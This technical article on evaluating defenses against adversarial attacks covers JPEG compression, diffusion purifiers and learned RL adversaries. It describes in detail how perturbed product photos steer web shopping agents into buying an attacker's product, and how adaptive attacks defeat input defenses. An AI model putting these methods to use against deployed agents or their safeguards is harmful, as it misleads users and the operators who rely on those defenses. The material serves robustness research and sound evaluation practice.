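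Each uᵢ is a random direction and σ is a small distance. The formula compares the loss on either side of x and favors directions in which the loss rises. Because the two points are some distance apart, the estimate smooths over jumps that ruin an ordinary gradient. A related family of attacks needs only the agent's final decision, not its scores.

A randomized defense interferes with this method because the loss changes between queries even when the attacker changes nothing. ME-Net reports good results against two query attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that both attacks do poorly against randomized defenses. Repeating each query and averaging the answers helps, but it takes more queries.

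This attack can be slow. A product photo in the PRAC shop has 157 × 220 pixels with three color values each, so testing every value separately would take more than 100,000 queries per step. With 100 queries per step and 60 steps, the attacker has to purify 6,000 pages. At the speeds Lin and colleagues measured, that takes under two hours with the four-step purifier DC-4, but more than three days with the original 200-step version.

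### Attacking an agent through JPEG compression

Most of JPEG compression is easy to differentiate, and only the rounding lacks a useful gradient. JPEG divides the strength of each pattern in an image block by a fixed number, rounds the result, and multiplies by the same number when it decompresses the image. Lin and colleagues' differentiable version of JPEG passes the gradient through the rounding unchanged.

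An attacker who ignores JPEG loses most of the perturbation to rounding. Suppose the program divides the strength of one fine pattern by 40 and rounds the result, and the clean image doesn't contain that pattern. If the attacker adds it at a strength of 14, it disappears, because 14/40 rounds to 0. At a strength of 21, it grows to 40, because 21/40 rounds to 1 and decompression multiplies that by 40. An attacker who optimizes through the compression can drop some patterns and make others just strong enough to round up.

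Seip and Hein tried this on four models with openly available weights. The agent sees five products in a row and buys one. The attacker controls a single product photo, about 7% of the page, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each attack runs 500 steps with the photo in one position, then 2,500 steps that average the gradients over all five positions, with a new competing product every 50 steps. This averaging applies EOT to the page instead of the defense. They attacked 40 products and tested each on 25 pages. For the adaptive version, they included a differentiable approximation of JPEG at quality 75 in the optimization, then measured success with real JPEG. The table shows how often the agent chose the attacker's product.

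| Model | No attack | Attack, no JPEG | JPEG, attack ignores it | JPEG, attack optimized through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

With five products to choose from, an agent would pick the attacker's about 20% of the time without any attack. In the non-adaptive test, JPEG brought the attack's success rate back to roughly that level on three of the four models, so that test alone would suggest that JPEG fully removes the attack's effect there. The adaptive attack raised the average success rate over the four models from 22.6% to 41.3%. On GLM-4.6V the increase was only about ten percentage points. JPEG may protect that model better, or the attack may have needed more work there, and we can't tell which from the success rates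 alone.

Seip and Hein doubt that JPEG is a practical defense, partly because it changes some pixel values by about 100, while the attacker may change them by only 8. That comparison isn't very informative, since the defender has no limit on how much it can change pixels. The relevant limit for the defender is how much JPEG lowers performance on clean inputs, which Seip and Hein leave as an open question.

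They also note that all the transformations they tested except Gaussian noise are deterministic, and that an attacker can include the deterministic ones in the optimization. But an attacker can use EOT to handle noise too. When Lin and colleagues averaged two draws per step against an agent that adds random noise with a standard deviation of 16, robust accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

### How adaptive tests became the norm

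In 2017, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial images. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses with an adaptive test, in which the attacker knows about the defense, rose from close to zero that year to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a single conference, ICLR 2018. The developers of all nine had argued that they would hold up against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. Athalye and colleagues call these "obfuscated gradients", a form of gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and Defense-GAN in part. Four of the nine show how input defenses in particular did, each at a budget from its own paper:

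| Defense | Accuracy under the developers' attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Best of five image transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, a learned purifier | 46% | 9% |

The developers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT made it routine. The two defenses that didn't depend on obfuscated gradients both retrain the model on adversarial examples without changing the input.

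The thirteen defenses in the 2020 study had been through peer review at major conferences, and almost all came with an adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen with well-known techniques. In their view, the developers had the right tools but often reused an attack designed for an earlier defense without changing it to fit their own. They conclude that no automatic procedure can replace an attack built for the particular defense. For one version of the Mixup Inference model, the developers' adaptive attack did about as much damage as an attack that ignored the defense. That was a warning sign, because the adaptive attack should have done far more.

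A weak attack can also harm a defense that uses it for training. One version of ME-Net was trained on adversarial examples made without EOT. It kept 50% accuracy against attacks of that kind, but 32% when the attacker used EOT to average over the defense's random draws. Ordinary adversarial training gives the same network more than 40% accuracy with no input defense.

### Stricter attacks on diffusion purifiers

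Diffusion purifiers were harder to attack because they combine randomness with long computations. DiffPure's developers reported robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 in 2022. In 2023, Lee and Kim (*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*) and then Chen and colleagues lowered this figure with better attacks. Li and colleagues collected these results and added their own. The table lists the attacks from weakest to strongest, all against the same defense, with a budget of 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 90% to 91%.

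| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4% |
| DiffPure's original evaluation, 2022 | 71.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | 53.5% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.1% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024: exact gradients, 20 draws, 200 steps | 45.8% |

BPDA had defeated many earlier defenses but was the weakest attack here. This is probably because a diffusion purifier redraws much of the image's fine detail, so treating it as a function that changes nothing gives a poor gradient. Li and colleagues saw no further gain from 40 draws or 400 steps. DiffPure's 45.8% is still far above the 9% that PixelDefend kept on the same dataset at almost the same budget. DiffPure therefore removes part of the weakness, but much less than its first results suggested.

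Li and colleagues also tried running the purifier with fewer denoising steps. Using DDIM, a sampler that adds no new noise while denoising, they measured 41.4% robust accuracy with one step and 41.2% with 100. The extra 99 steps greatly increased the computation needed for an exact gradient but did not make the classifier more robust. Their own purifier, ADBM, uses a diffusion model trained to turn attacked images back into clean ones, and gained 4.4 points over DiffPure on average.

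Scoring rules have also changed. *DiffBreak* evaluates purifiers by a majority vote over several purified copies of each input, and Lin and colleagues adopted the idea for agents.

Some recent work still relies on non-adaptive attacks. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, call such attacks the practical setting and report that a purifier without a diffusion model, trained only on CIFAR-10, beats diffusion purifiers on the much larger ImageNet dataset. Their result may well be useful to an operator who can keep the defense secret. But DiffPure's figure fell so far under better attacks that we can't infer from this result which kind of purifier would do better against an informed attacker.

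*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, January 2026) reported 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. This is 2.07 points above the previous best. ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-10 and the budget is half as large, so the figure isn't comparable with those in the DiffPure table. The purifier takes about a second per image and fewer than 38 denoising steps, so computing exact gradients is practical.

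It also adds much more noise than earlier purifiers. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks", but also state that the defense doesn't depend on obfuscated gradients. Extra noise can disrupt a perturbation, but it can also make gradients less reliable, which an attacker can counter by averaging gradients over more draws of the noise. An attack with many draws per step is needed to show how much of the gain is real.

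By November 2026, Lin and colleagues had applied this kind of test to web agents. They started from a perturbation built without knowledge of the defense and optimized it through the purifier for another 60 steps, on the exact page the agent would see, with a perturbation budget of 64/255. Robust accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG at quality 60, from 87.5% to 57.5% with DC-4, and from 89.2% to 80.8% with a version of DC-4 that adds more noise outside the regions of high attention. Lin and colleagues treat the adaptive figures for purifiers as upper limits on the true robust accuracy. They averaged over only two draws per step, a tenth as many as Li and colleagues used against DiffPure, so an attack that used more computation might lower these figures further.

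## Attacking a whole episode instead of one observation

The shopping agent makes one choice on each page, so the change that most harms that choice is also the worst attack on the task. A walking robot may make a thousand choices in an episode, and an error that does almost no harm at first can lead to a state where the next error is disastrous. An attack that follows gradients through the defense, even when BPDA or EOT makes them usable, maximizes a loss at the current step, so it can be strong against the defense but do little harm to the agent over the whole episode.

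Knowing the defense and planning ahead are separate abilities, so an attack can have either, both or neither:

| | Ignores the defense | Takes the defense into account |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: picks the worst change for the current step | PGD on the agent alone | PGD through the defense and the agent |
| Planned: minimizes the return of the whole episode | Learned adversary trained on the undefended agent | Learned adversary trained on the defended agent |

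Some published tests use attackers that plan ahead but don't account for the defense. For example, Luu and colleagues trained an adversary without vector quantization, and it left Ant with a return of 4,569 when quantization was on. An adversary trained with quantization on might have pushed the return much lower.

### How a greedy attack can do less harm

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a fork. If it takes the road, it reaches the depot late and earns 6. If it takes the bridge, it earns nothing for that step, then earns 10 if it drives straight across or −20 if it turns and falls into the river. Without an attack, the robot crosses the bridge and earns 10. The attacker's budget is large enough to reverse the robot's choice at the fork, on the bridge, or both.

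A greedy attacker pushes the robot away from its preferred action at every step. At the fork, that sends it down the road, where it earns 6 and the episode ends. An attack on the robot's reward estimates has the same flaw. The robot learned those estimates in episodes without an attacker, so they are 10 for the bridge and 6 for the road, and the attacker steers it to the road. A planned attacker does nothing at the fork, waits until the robot is on the bridge, and then makes it turn.

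We can find the planned attack by working backward. On the bridge, the attacker can choose between 10 and −20, so the bridge is worth −20. At the fork, the attacker can choose between the road, worth 6, and the bridge, worth −20, so the fork is also worth −20.

Which defense is useful also depends on which of the two attacks is used. The table gives the robot's return and the recovery score for a defense that works in only one place.

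| Where the defense works | Greedy attack | Score | Planned attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6 | | −20 | |
| At the fork | −20 | −6.5 | −20 | 0 |
| On the bridge | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.87 |

Protecting the fork is useless, but it looks harmful in the greedy test because the robot now reaches the bridge, where the attack succeeds. Protecting the bridge prevents the worst outcome, but it scores 0 in the greedy test.

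*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses small decision problems like this one to prove that each of four common greedy objectives can miss the worst attack. The four are making the best action less likely, making the worst action more likely, lowering the estimated reward, and moving the agent's choice of action as far as possible from its choice without an attack.

### The best attack as a decision problem

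*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives the general form of this backward reasoning. It defines a state-adversarial decision process, which is an ordinary decision problem plus a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. With a pixel budget, B(s) contains every image within ε of the true one. For a fixed agent, the lowest value V that an attacker can force from state s satisfies

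V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

Here a is the agent's action, R is the reward and s′ is the next state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The V on the right is the value under continued attack, which the greedy attacker's estimate leaves out. In the example, V would be −20 for the bridge, where the robot's own estimate is 10. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for V converges on the correct values.

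This is the equation for finding the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it takes a minimum instead of a maximum. The attacker has its own decision problem, in which its action is the observation it shows the agent and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. An input defense d changes π(a | s̃) to π(a | d(s̃)). If the defense or the agent has a memory, the attacker's state must include the contents of that memory.

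*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to attackers who can also change the true state, the agent's action or its reward. McMahan, Wu and colleagues split each step into four moments, one for each thing the attacker might change, and let the attacker choose again at each moment using everything revealed so far in that step. The attacker still faces an ordinary decision problem, and can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the agent's policy, as long as rewards take a limited number of values or the attacker can't change them. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can learn the best attack from a polynomial number of interactions.

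Their demonstration is a 10 × 10 grid with lava in some cells. The agent has 20 moves to get from one corner to the opposite one, and earns 1 for each move that ends in the goal. The shortest route takes 18 moves, so the best return is 3. Each step into lava subtracts 20. The attacker can act only in two corner regions, but the best observation attack there lowers the return to −100, the equivalent of five steps into lava.

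A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical for the attacker. There are about 10^17,000 different 84 × 84 grayscale images, so nobody can list the possible observations of an Atari agent, let alone compute a value for each. McMahan and colleagues' method covers agents that remember a limited history, but the computation it needs depends on the size of a table with an entry for every possible history. With only 100 observations and a memory of four steps, the table already has 100 million entries. For realistic agents, the attacker has to settle for an approximate solution.

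### Training an adversary

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, approximate it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Later papers call the attack SA-RL. It works as follows:

1. A neural network, the adversary, receives the true state and proposes a change to each number in it.
2. The program clips the changes to the budget.
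3. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the environment moves to the next state.
4. The adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
5. After a batch of steps, PPO adjusts the network so that changes that led to low returns for the agent become more likely.

SA-RL needs no gradient from the agent, which is a big advantage for an evaluator because defenses that round, search or draw random numbers need no special treatment. The evaluator switches the defense on while the adversary trains, and the adversary learns by trial and error what gets through. But the adversary has to choose as many numbers as the observation contains, which is 11 for Hopper, 111 for Ant and 28,224 for a typical Atari agent. When Sun, Zheng and colleagues used SA-RL to attack a Pong agent with a perfect score of 21, its score fell only to 20.

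Their own attack, PA-AD, makes the search smaller by dividing the work between two components:

1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, receives the true state and chooses which action to push the agent toward.
2. The actor, which needs no training, uses the agent's gradients to find the observation within the budget that pushes it furthest in that direction.
3. The agent acts, and the director receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

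In Pong, the director has six actions to choose from instead of 28,224 numbers to set. With the same amount of training as SA-RL, PA-AD took the Pong agent from 21 to −21, while the best greedy attack took it to −14. (The budget was 0.0002, so storing the frame as an 8-bit image would erase this attack too.)

Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that PA-AD finds the worst possible attack if the director and the actor both solve their parts perfectly. In practice neither does, because the director is a network with limited training and the actor usually took a single FGSM step. The gradient problem also returns, because the actor needs gradients through the purifier when the agent has one. If the actor doesn't account for the purifier, even a well-trained director may have little effect.

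### Agents that had looked robust

Sun, Zheng and colleagues ran both learned adversaries against two kinds of agent built to resist observation attacks. Neither has an input defense, but the results show how much a robustness claim depends on the attack used to test it. SA-PPO training penalizes an agent if a small perturbation can change its actions much. ATLA-PPO agents train with the same kind of penalty, but they also have a memory and train against an adversary that learns alongside them.

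The table also includes two gradient attacks. The action attack moves the agent's action as far as possible from the clean one. Robust Sarsa, or RS, first learns its own estimate of the agent's future reward and then attacks by lowering that estimate. During learning, a penalty keeps the estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly. RS looks ahead to some extent, but it learns its estimate from episodes without an attack.

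| Agent | No attack | Action attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| Hopper, ATLA-PPO | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| Walker, SA-PPO | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| Walker, ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| HalfCheetah, ATLA-PPO | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
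| Ant, SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| Ant, ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |

PA-AD pushed the SA-PPO Ant's return below zero. Someone who tested the agent only with the action attack, at the same budget, would conclude that the attack did no harm.

Planning doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. RS did more damage than SA-RL to two of the ATLA-PPO agents, and SA-RL reduced an ordinary HalfCheetah agent's reward to −660, compared with −356 under PA-AD.

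Part of PA-AD's lead may come from a longer search, since its results are the best of 50 trained adversaries and those for RS are the best of 30 reward estimates. Picking the lowest of 50 noisy averages also exaggerates the damage. For the SA-PPO Ant, I estimate this adds around 300 points if all 50 adversaries were equally good, far too little to explain a drop from 2,511 to −1,296. Rerunning the selected adversary on new episodes removes the bias.

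### What it costs to retrain for each defense

A learned adversary exploits the reactions of the agent it was trained against. A defense changes those reactions, so the evaluator has to retrain the adversary against each defended agent.

Training a PA-AD adversary on one RTX 2080 Ti gaming graphics card took about 1.4 hours for Hopper, Walker or HalfCheetah and 3.8 hours for Ant. At that rate, fifty adversaries for a single Ant agent take nearly 190 hours. Running the defense at every training step adds more time. Vector quantization takes about 0.4 milliseconds per step, which adds roughly half an hour over the five million steps of an Ant adversary. A purifier that takes 1.05 seconds per step, as DC-4 does on a shop page, would add 24 days to a shorter run of two million steps if the steps ran one after another.

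Training one adversary isn't enough, because most training settings produce a weak one. Sun, Zheng and colleagues tried 216 combinations of settings for each attack on an ordinary Walker agent, whose return without an attack was 4,472. With SA-RL, only one combination brought the return below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. With PA-AD, about a fifth of the combinations brought it below 2,000. Ten combinations picked at random would include a strong PA-AD adversary about 89% of the time, but even 100 would include the strong SA-RL adversary less than half the time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries per agent. A paper's finding that a learned adversary did little harm to a defended agent therefore depends heavily on how many adversaries were trained.

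### Changing what the observation means

SHIFT, the November 2025 attack that removes pedestrians from a driving agent's view, instead uses a diffusion model, which Sun, Liu and colleagues train on ordinary episodes to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, they adjust the image in two ways at each denoising step. One adjustment pushes the agent toward an action with a low estimated reward in the true state. The other keeps the image looking normal, as measured by an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds clean frames well but strange ones badly.

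The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O generates each frame from the true history, so the scene stays close to reality except for a change such as a missing pedestrian. SHIFT-I generates each frame from the frames the agent has already received, so the agent follows an imaginary episode in which the car may already have passed the crosswalk. Each environment needs its own diffusion model, but the same model works against different agents without retraining.

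In the Atari game Freeway, a plain agent scored 34.1 without an attack. An agent with the diffusion defense DP-DQN scored 29.0 under PGD and PA-AD with a budget of 15/255. It scored 21.8 under SHIFT-O and 10.6 under SHIFT-I.

The other diffusion defense, DMBP, also did badly, though worse in some cases than in others. The recovery scores below use the plain agent as the undefended agent.

| Environment | No attack | SHIFT-O, undefended | SHIFT-O, DMBP | Score | SHIFT-I, undefended | SHIFT-I, DMBP | Score |
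|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | −14.0 | 0.17 | −21.0 | −20.6 | 0.01 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 | 22.0 | 0.63 | 12.2 | 19.2 | 0.32 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354.0 | −184.8 | 0.39 | −318.0 | −302.0 | 0.04 |
| Driving simulator | 40.3 | 9.8 | 20.8 | 0.36 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0.00 |

DMBP restored some of the return under SHIFT-O in every environment, but almost none under SHIFT-I except in Freeway. Each return is an average of ten runs, which sometimes vary enormously, especially in Doom. DMBP relies on past observations, which probably helps when the false frames stay close to the true history but not when the whole history is false.

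SHIFT's attacker knows the agent's defenses but also has no pixel budget, so that knowledge alone doesn't explain the lower returns. Dropping the budget enlarges B(s) in the equation for the best attack, which can lower the minimum even if the attacker learns nothing new about the defense. To isolate the effect of knowing the defense, an evaluator would run SHIFT twice with the same generator, once guided by the agent alone and once by the agent with its defense.

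SHIFT isn't a fully planned attack either. Its guidance uses the agent's ordinary reward estimate, so at the fork it would send the robot down the road.

Attacking fewer frames does not always mean that the agent sees more true ones. When SHIFT-I attacked a quarter of the frames instead of all of them, the DP-DQN agent's Freeway score fell further, from 10.6 to 7.4. SHIFT-I still replaces the frames in between to maintain its imaginary episode, so the agent never receives the clean frames that help agents recover from other sparse attacks. SHIFT-O lets true frames through, and attacking a quarter as often raised the score from 21.8 to 28.0.

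### When attacker and defender both adapt

In all these tests, the agent stays fixed while the attacker learns. If the defender can respond, its goal is to find the policy that does best against the worst attack on that policy. McMahan and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then picks the best response. An adaptive test has the same order of moves.

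Finding the best defense is harder than finding the best attack. Even approximating the best defense is NP-hard when the attacker can change observations, so no polynomial-time method is known for the general case. The problem becomes tractable in a fully observable environment with a fixed number of steps if the attacker can't change observations. In the lava grid, a defender who knows which two regions are exposed can still earn 3 against the strongest attack by routing the agent between them, without altering its observations.

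There may be no single best policy among those that use only the current observation. The 2020 paper that introduced the state-adversarial decision process proves that improving the agent's result from one state can make its result from another worse. In the paper's three-state example, an attacker can swap some of the states in the agent's view. The policy that is best without an attack then earns nothing, while a policy that acts at random still earns something because it doesn't depend on the observation.

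Memory can help more than randomness. In another grid, Zhang, Chen and colleagues let the attacker report any cell next to the agent's true position as the agent's location, and the agent repeatedly hit the same trap. Cleaning up images wouldn't fix this, since every false position is also a valid position. A policy with memory, computed for that particular attacker, earned almost the full reward, though a new attacker might still beat it.

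ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries, is meant to keep up with new attackers. It trains the agent against a fixed adversary for one round, then the adversary against a fixed agent for one round, and repeats. On Ant, the worst return over six kinds of attack rose from −872 for an ordinary agent to 3,765 for an ATLA agent with memory and the smoothness penalty. A later attack, PA-AD, reduced the ATLA agent's return to 220.

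Sun, Zheng and colleagues put PA-AD into the same training loop, and the new Ant agent scored 2,986 against it. But some of the resistance agents learn is specific to the attack they train against. The Hopper agent trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 under PA-AD and 1,529 under SA-RL.

An evaluator has to freeze one version of the agent and its defense, then train several kinds of new adversaries against that version. The adversary left over from training is a poor test because the agent has already adapted to it. Results for one version may not hold for the next. In one ATLA run on Hopper, the agent's return under the RS attack was 1,089 after 60% of training, 3,181 after 80%, and 2,244 at the end.

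## Computing and reading the adaptive gap

An evaluator freezes the agent and its defense, then measures the defense's recovery score twice, once against attacks designed without considering the defense and once against attacks designed to account for it. The adaptive gap is the first score minus the second.

### The formula

Zhang and colleagues define the gap as

Gap = mean Rec(non-adaptive) − mean Rec(adaptive)

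Each recovery score is averaged over attack objectives, budgets and optimizers before subtracting, which gives one gap for each combination of agent, task and defense.

The formula gets simpler for a single task, budget and kind of attack. Let Dₙ be the defended agent's return under the non-adaptive attack and Dₐ its return under the adaptive one. Both scores use the same clean return C and the same undefended attacked return A, so

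Gap = (Dₙ − A) / (C − A) − (Dₐ − A) / (C − A) = (Dₙ − Dₐ) / (C − A)

The gap is therefore the drop in defended return divided by the loss that the attack caused without a defense. Suppose an agent earns 900 on clean observations and 100 under attack. A defense raises the return under attack to 700, and an attacker who knows about the defense lowers it to 500. The recovery scores are 0.75 and 0.50, so the gap is 0.25, which means that knowing about the defense let the attacker restore a quarter of the original loss.

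A drops out of the numerator but stays in the denominator, so the gap depends on how strong the attack on the undefended agent was. If that attack had left the agent with 500 points instead of 100, the same drop of 200 points would give a gap of 0.50. Like the recovery score, the gap can take almost any value when the loss is tiny. Pooling helps here too. The evaluator divides the total drop over all cases by the total loss. Publishing the drop in points is also useful because it doesn't depend on A.

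The gap is noisier than either defended return because it contains the errors of both. If the two returns are equally noisy and independent, the gap's error is about 1.4 times the error of one return. Using the same seeds or the same web pages for both attacks cancels some of the noise. Both averages also have to cover the same cases, which they don't if the evaluator skips the adaptive attack on the slowest tasks.

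### Why non-adaptive results can only overstate a defense

An attacker who knows about a defense can always ignore that knowledge and use the non-adaptive attack. The best informed attacker therefore does at least as much damage as the uninformed one. If D* is the lowest return that any attacker can force on the defended agent within the budget, then

D* ≤ Dₙ and D* ≤ Dₐ

The second inequality holds because the adaptive attack in the test is only one of the attacks an informed attacker could use. So both recovery scores are upper bounds on the defense's worst-case recovery. The non-adaptive score overstates that recovery by at least the measured gap, and possibly by much more.

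This argument assumes that the two attackers have the same perturbation budget and the same access to the environment. It applies to expected returns, so chance can still produce a small exception in a finite test. It also applies to the best possible informed attacker, and the tester's adaptive attack may be weaker than that. An evaluator should therefore include the non-adaptive attack among the adaptive attacker's options and report the lowest result. Lin and colleagues do this for each of their shop pages. They craft two new perturbations through the defense, add the original one crafted without it, and count the most effective of the three. They score all three on fresh random draws of the purifier's noise.

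The two attackers should also get the same computation. In Lin and colleagues' test, some of the gap could come from the adaptive attack's 60 extra steps rather than from the attacker's knowledge of the defense. Giving the non-adaptive attack 60 more steps against the undefended agent would separate the two effects.

### Obscurity to an adversary

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave this problem a general form. They define a model's adversarial risk, L, as its expected loss when every input is replaced by the worst one within the budget. Computing L exactly isn't feasible for a large network, so a tester measures L̂(f), the loss under one particular attack f. This can't be higher than L, and the difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

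Obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f)

A model has high obscurity to an attack if it has many weaknesses that the attack fails to find. For a non-adaptive attack n and an adaptive attack a,

Obscurity(n) = [L̂(a) − L̂(n)] + Obscurity(a)

The term in brackets is the measured gap, in units of loss. The last term is what the adaptive attack still misses. Suppose a defended classifier keeps 75% accuracy under the non-adaptive attack and 40% under the adaptive one, while a perfect attack would leave 5%. Its obscurity to the non-adaptive attack is 70 points (75 − 5), but the tester measures a gap of only 35 points (75 − 40).

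If the adaptive attack reaches the lowest possible result, no other attack can lower it further, so the gap equals the obscurity. This happened with the high-level guided denoiser, a network trained to clean images so that a classifier's outputs match those for the originals. It won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attackers who didn't know which defense they faced. In what its developers called a "white-box" test, they built the perturbations against the classifier alone. Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on ImageNet with a budget of 2/255 and measured 75% accuracy. When they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as one network, accuracy fell to 0%.

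The same can happen with a detector, where the gap is a difference in detection rates. PixelCNN, an image model, can flag attacked images because it assigns them low probability. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of clean images, it caught 99.7% of attacked ones. When Uesato and colleagues added the improbability score to the attacker's loss, the detector caught none of them.

They suggest asking, before running any attack, whether the planned test would find the model's weaknesses if it had any. For an input defense, a non-adaptive test often wouldn't, because its perturbations target the weaknesses of the undefended model, and the defended system may have quite different ones. Even unlimited computing time doesn't guarantee that such a test will find them.

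### Four defenses on a simulated robot

Luu and colleagues ran both tests on the same input defenses, so their tables allow a complete calculation. Two of the defenses, an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, are denoisers trained after the agent had finished learning. The other two, vector quantization and rounding each sensor reading separately, were active while the agent trained.

Their white-box attacker knows the defense and their grey-box attacker doesn't. The results here are for the learned adversary PA-AD on Ant, with a budget of 0.15. The undefended agent earns 6,859 on clean observations and −962 under attack, a loss of 7,821. For the autoencoder, the calculation is

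Non-adaptive: (1,384 + 962) / 7,821 ≈ 0.30

Adaptive: (−154 + 962) / 7,821 ≈ 0.10

Gap: (1,384 + 154) / 7,821 ≈ 0.20

| Defense | Return, attack ignores it | Return, attack includes it | Non-adaptive score | Adaptive score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 1,384 | −154 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Variational autoencoder | 1,646 | −150 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Separate rounding | 899 | 719 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
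| Vector quantization | 4,569 | 4,103 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

Both denoisers beat separate rounding in the non-adaptive test, but in the adaptive test they lose about two thirds of their benefit and do worse than separate rounding. Luu and colleagues explain that the denoisers are neural networks, which an attacker can easily exploit because gradients pass straight through them.

Vector quantization kept most of its benefit under the adaptive attack. Because the agent was trained with quantization, its score of 0.65 reflects both quantizing observations and having learned from quantized ones. About three quarters of the 0.35 shortfall from a perfect score comes from the retrained agent's lower clean return of 4,785, and the rest comes from the adaptive attack. An evaluator could separate the effect of retraining from that of quantizing observations by attacking the retrained agent with quantization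 switched off.

The gap of 0.02 for separate rounding is probably noise, because it comes from a difference of 180 points between two five-run averages with standard deviations of 367 and 513. The autoencoder's difference of 1,538 is much larger than its spread.

The two small gaps also call for caution because a better attack might widen them. Luu and colleagues expected rounding and quantization to resist informed attackers because neither is differentiable, but that resistance may be only gradient masking.

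### How the choice of test changes the ranking

The gap for separate rounding doesn't stay small on other tasks. The next table shows the two scores and the gap for the same attack on all five tasks in the study.

| Task | Separate rounding | Gap | Vector quantization | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.24 → 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.71 → 0.65 | 0.06 |
| Hopper | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 → 0.66 | 0.15 |
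| Walker2d | 0.94 → 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.77 → 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.74 → 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.63 → 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Reacher | 0.23 → 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.05 |

Someone who ran only the non-adaptive test would choose separate rounding on Walker2d and Inverted Pendulum, but vector quantization does better on all five tasks under the adaptive test. So the non-adaptive test can overstate some defenses more than others, enough to rank a weaker defense first.

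Under PA-AD alone, the mean recovery score for separate rounding over the five tasks fell from 0.49 in the grey-box setting to 0.21 in the white-box setting. The drop looks smaller in Luu and colleagues' summary, where separate rounding improved performance over the undefended agent by 31% in the grey-box setting and 20% in the white-box. Those percentages average over six conditions, including clean observations and random noise, which are the same in both settings.

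Using only one attack can also exaggerate the gap. On Inverted Pendulum, when the attacker didn't know about the rounding, Robust Sarsa (RS) brought the return down to 434 and PA-AD only to 789. An uninformed attacker who tried several attacks would have found that RS was stronger. If we use the lowest return in each condition, the score falls from 0.38 to 0.15, so the gap is 0.23 instead of 0.70. This gap is better to publish because it is fairer to the uninformed attacker.

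### Why the gap needs the adaptive score beside it

A defense that does nothing has a gap of exactly zero, because it provides no benefit for an informed attacker to remove. The size of the gap depends partly on how much the defense recovered to begin with, so a small gap alone is not a reason to recommend a defense.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, JPEG compression and median filtering recovered the most under non-adaptive attack and also had the largest gaps, probably because both are deterministic. Gaussian noise had a smaller gap, but its recovery was weak throughout and sometimes negative. Ranking the three defenses by smallest gap alone would put Gaussian noise first, even though it was the least useful.

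Large gaps can be just as misleading. The next table gives accuracy figures from Lin and colleagues on 60 shop pages with a budget of 64/255. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Defense | Attack ignores it | Attack includes it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 30.0 |
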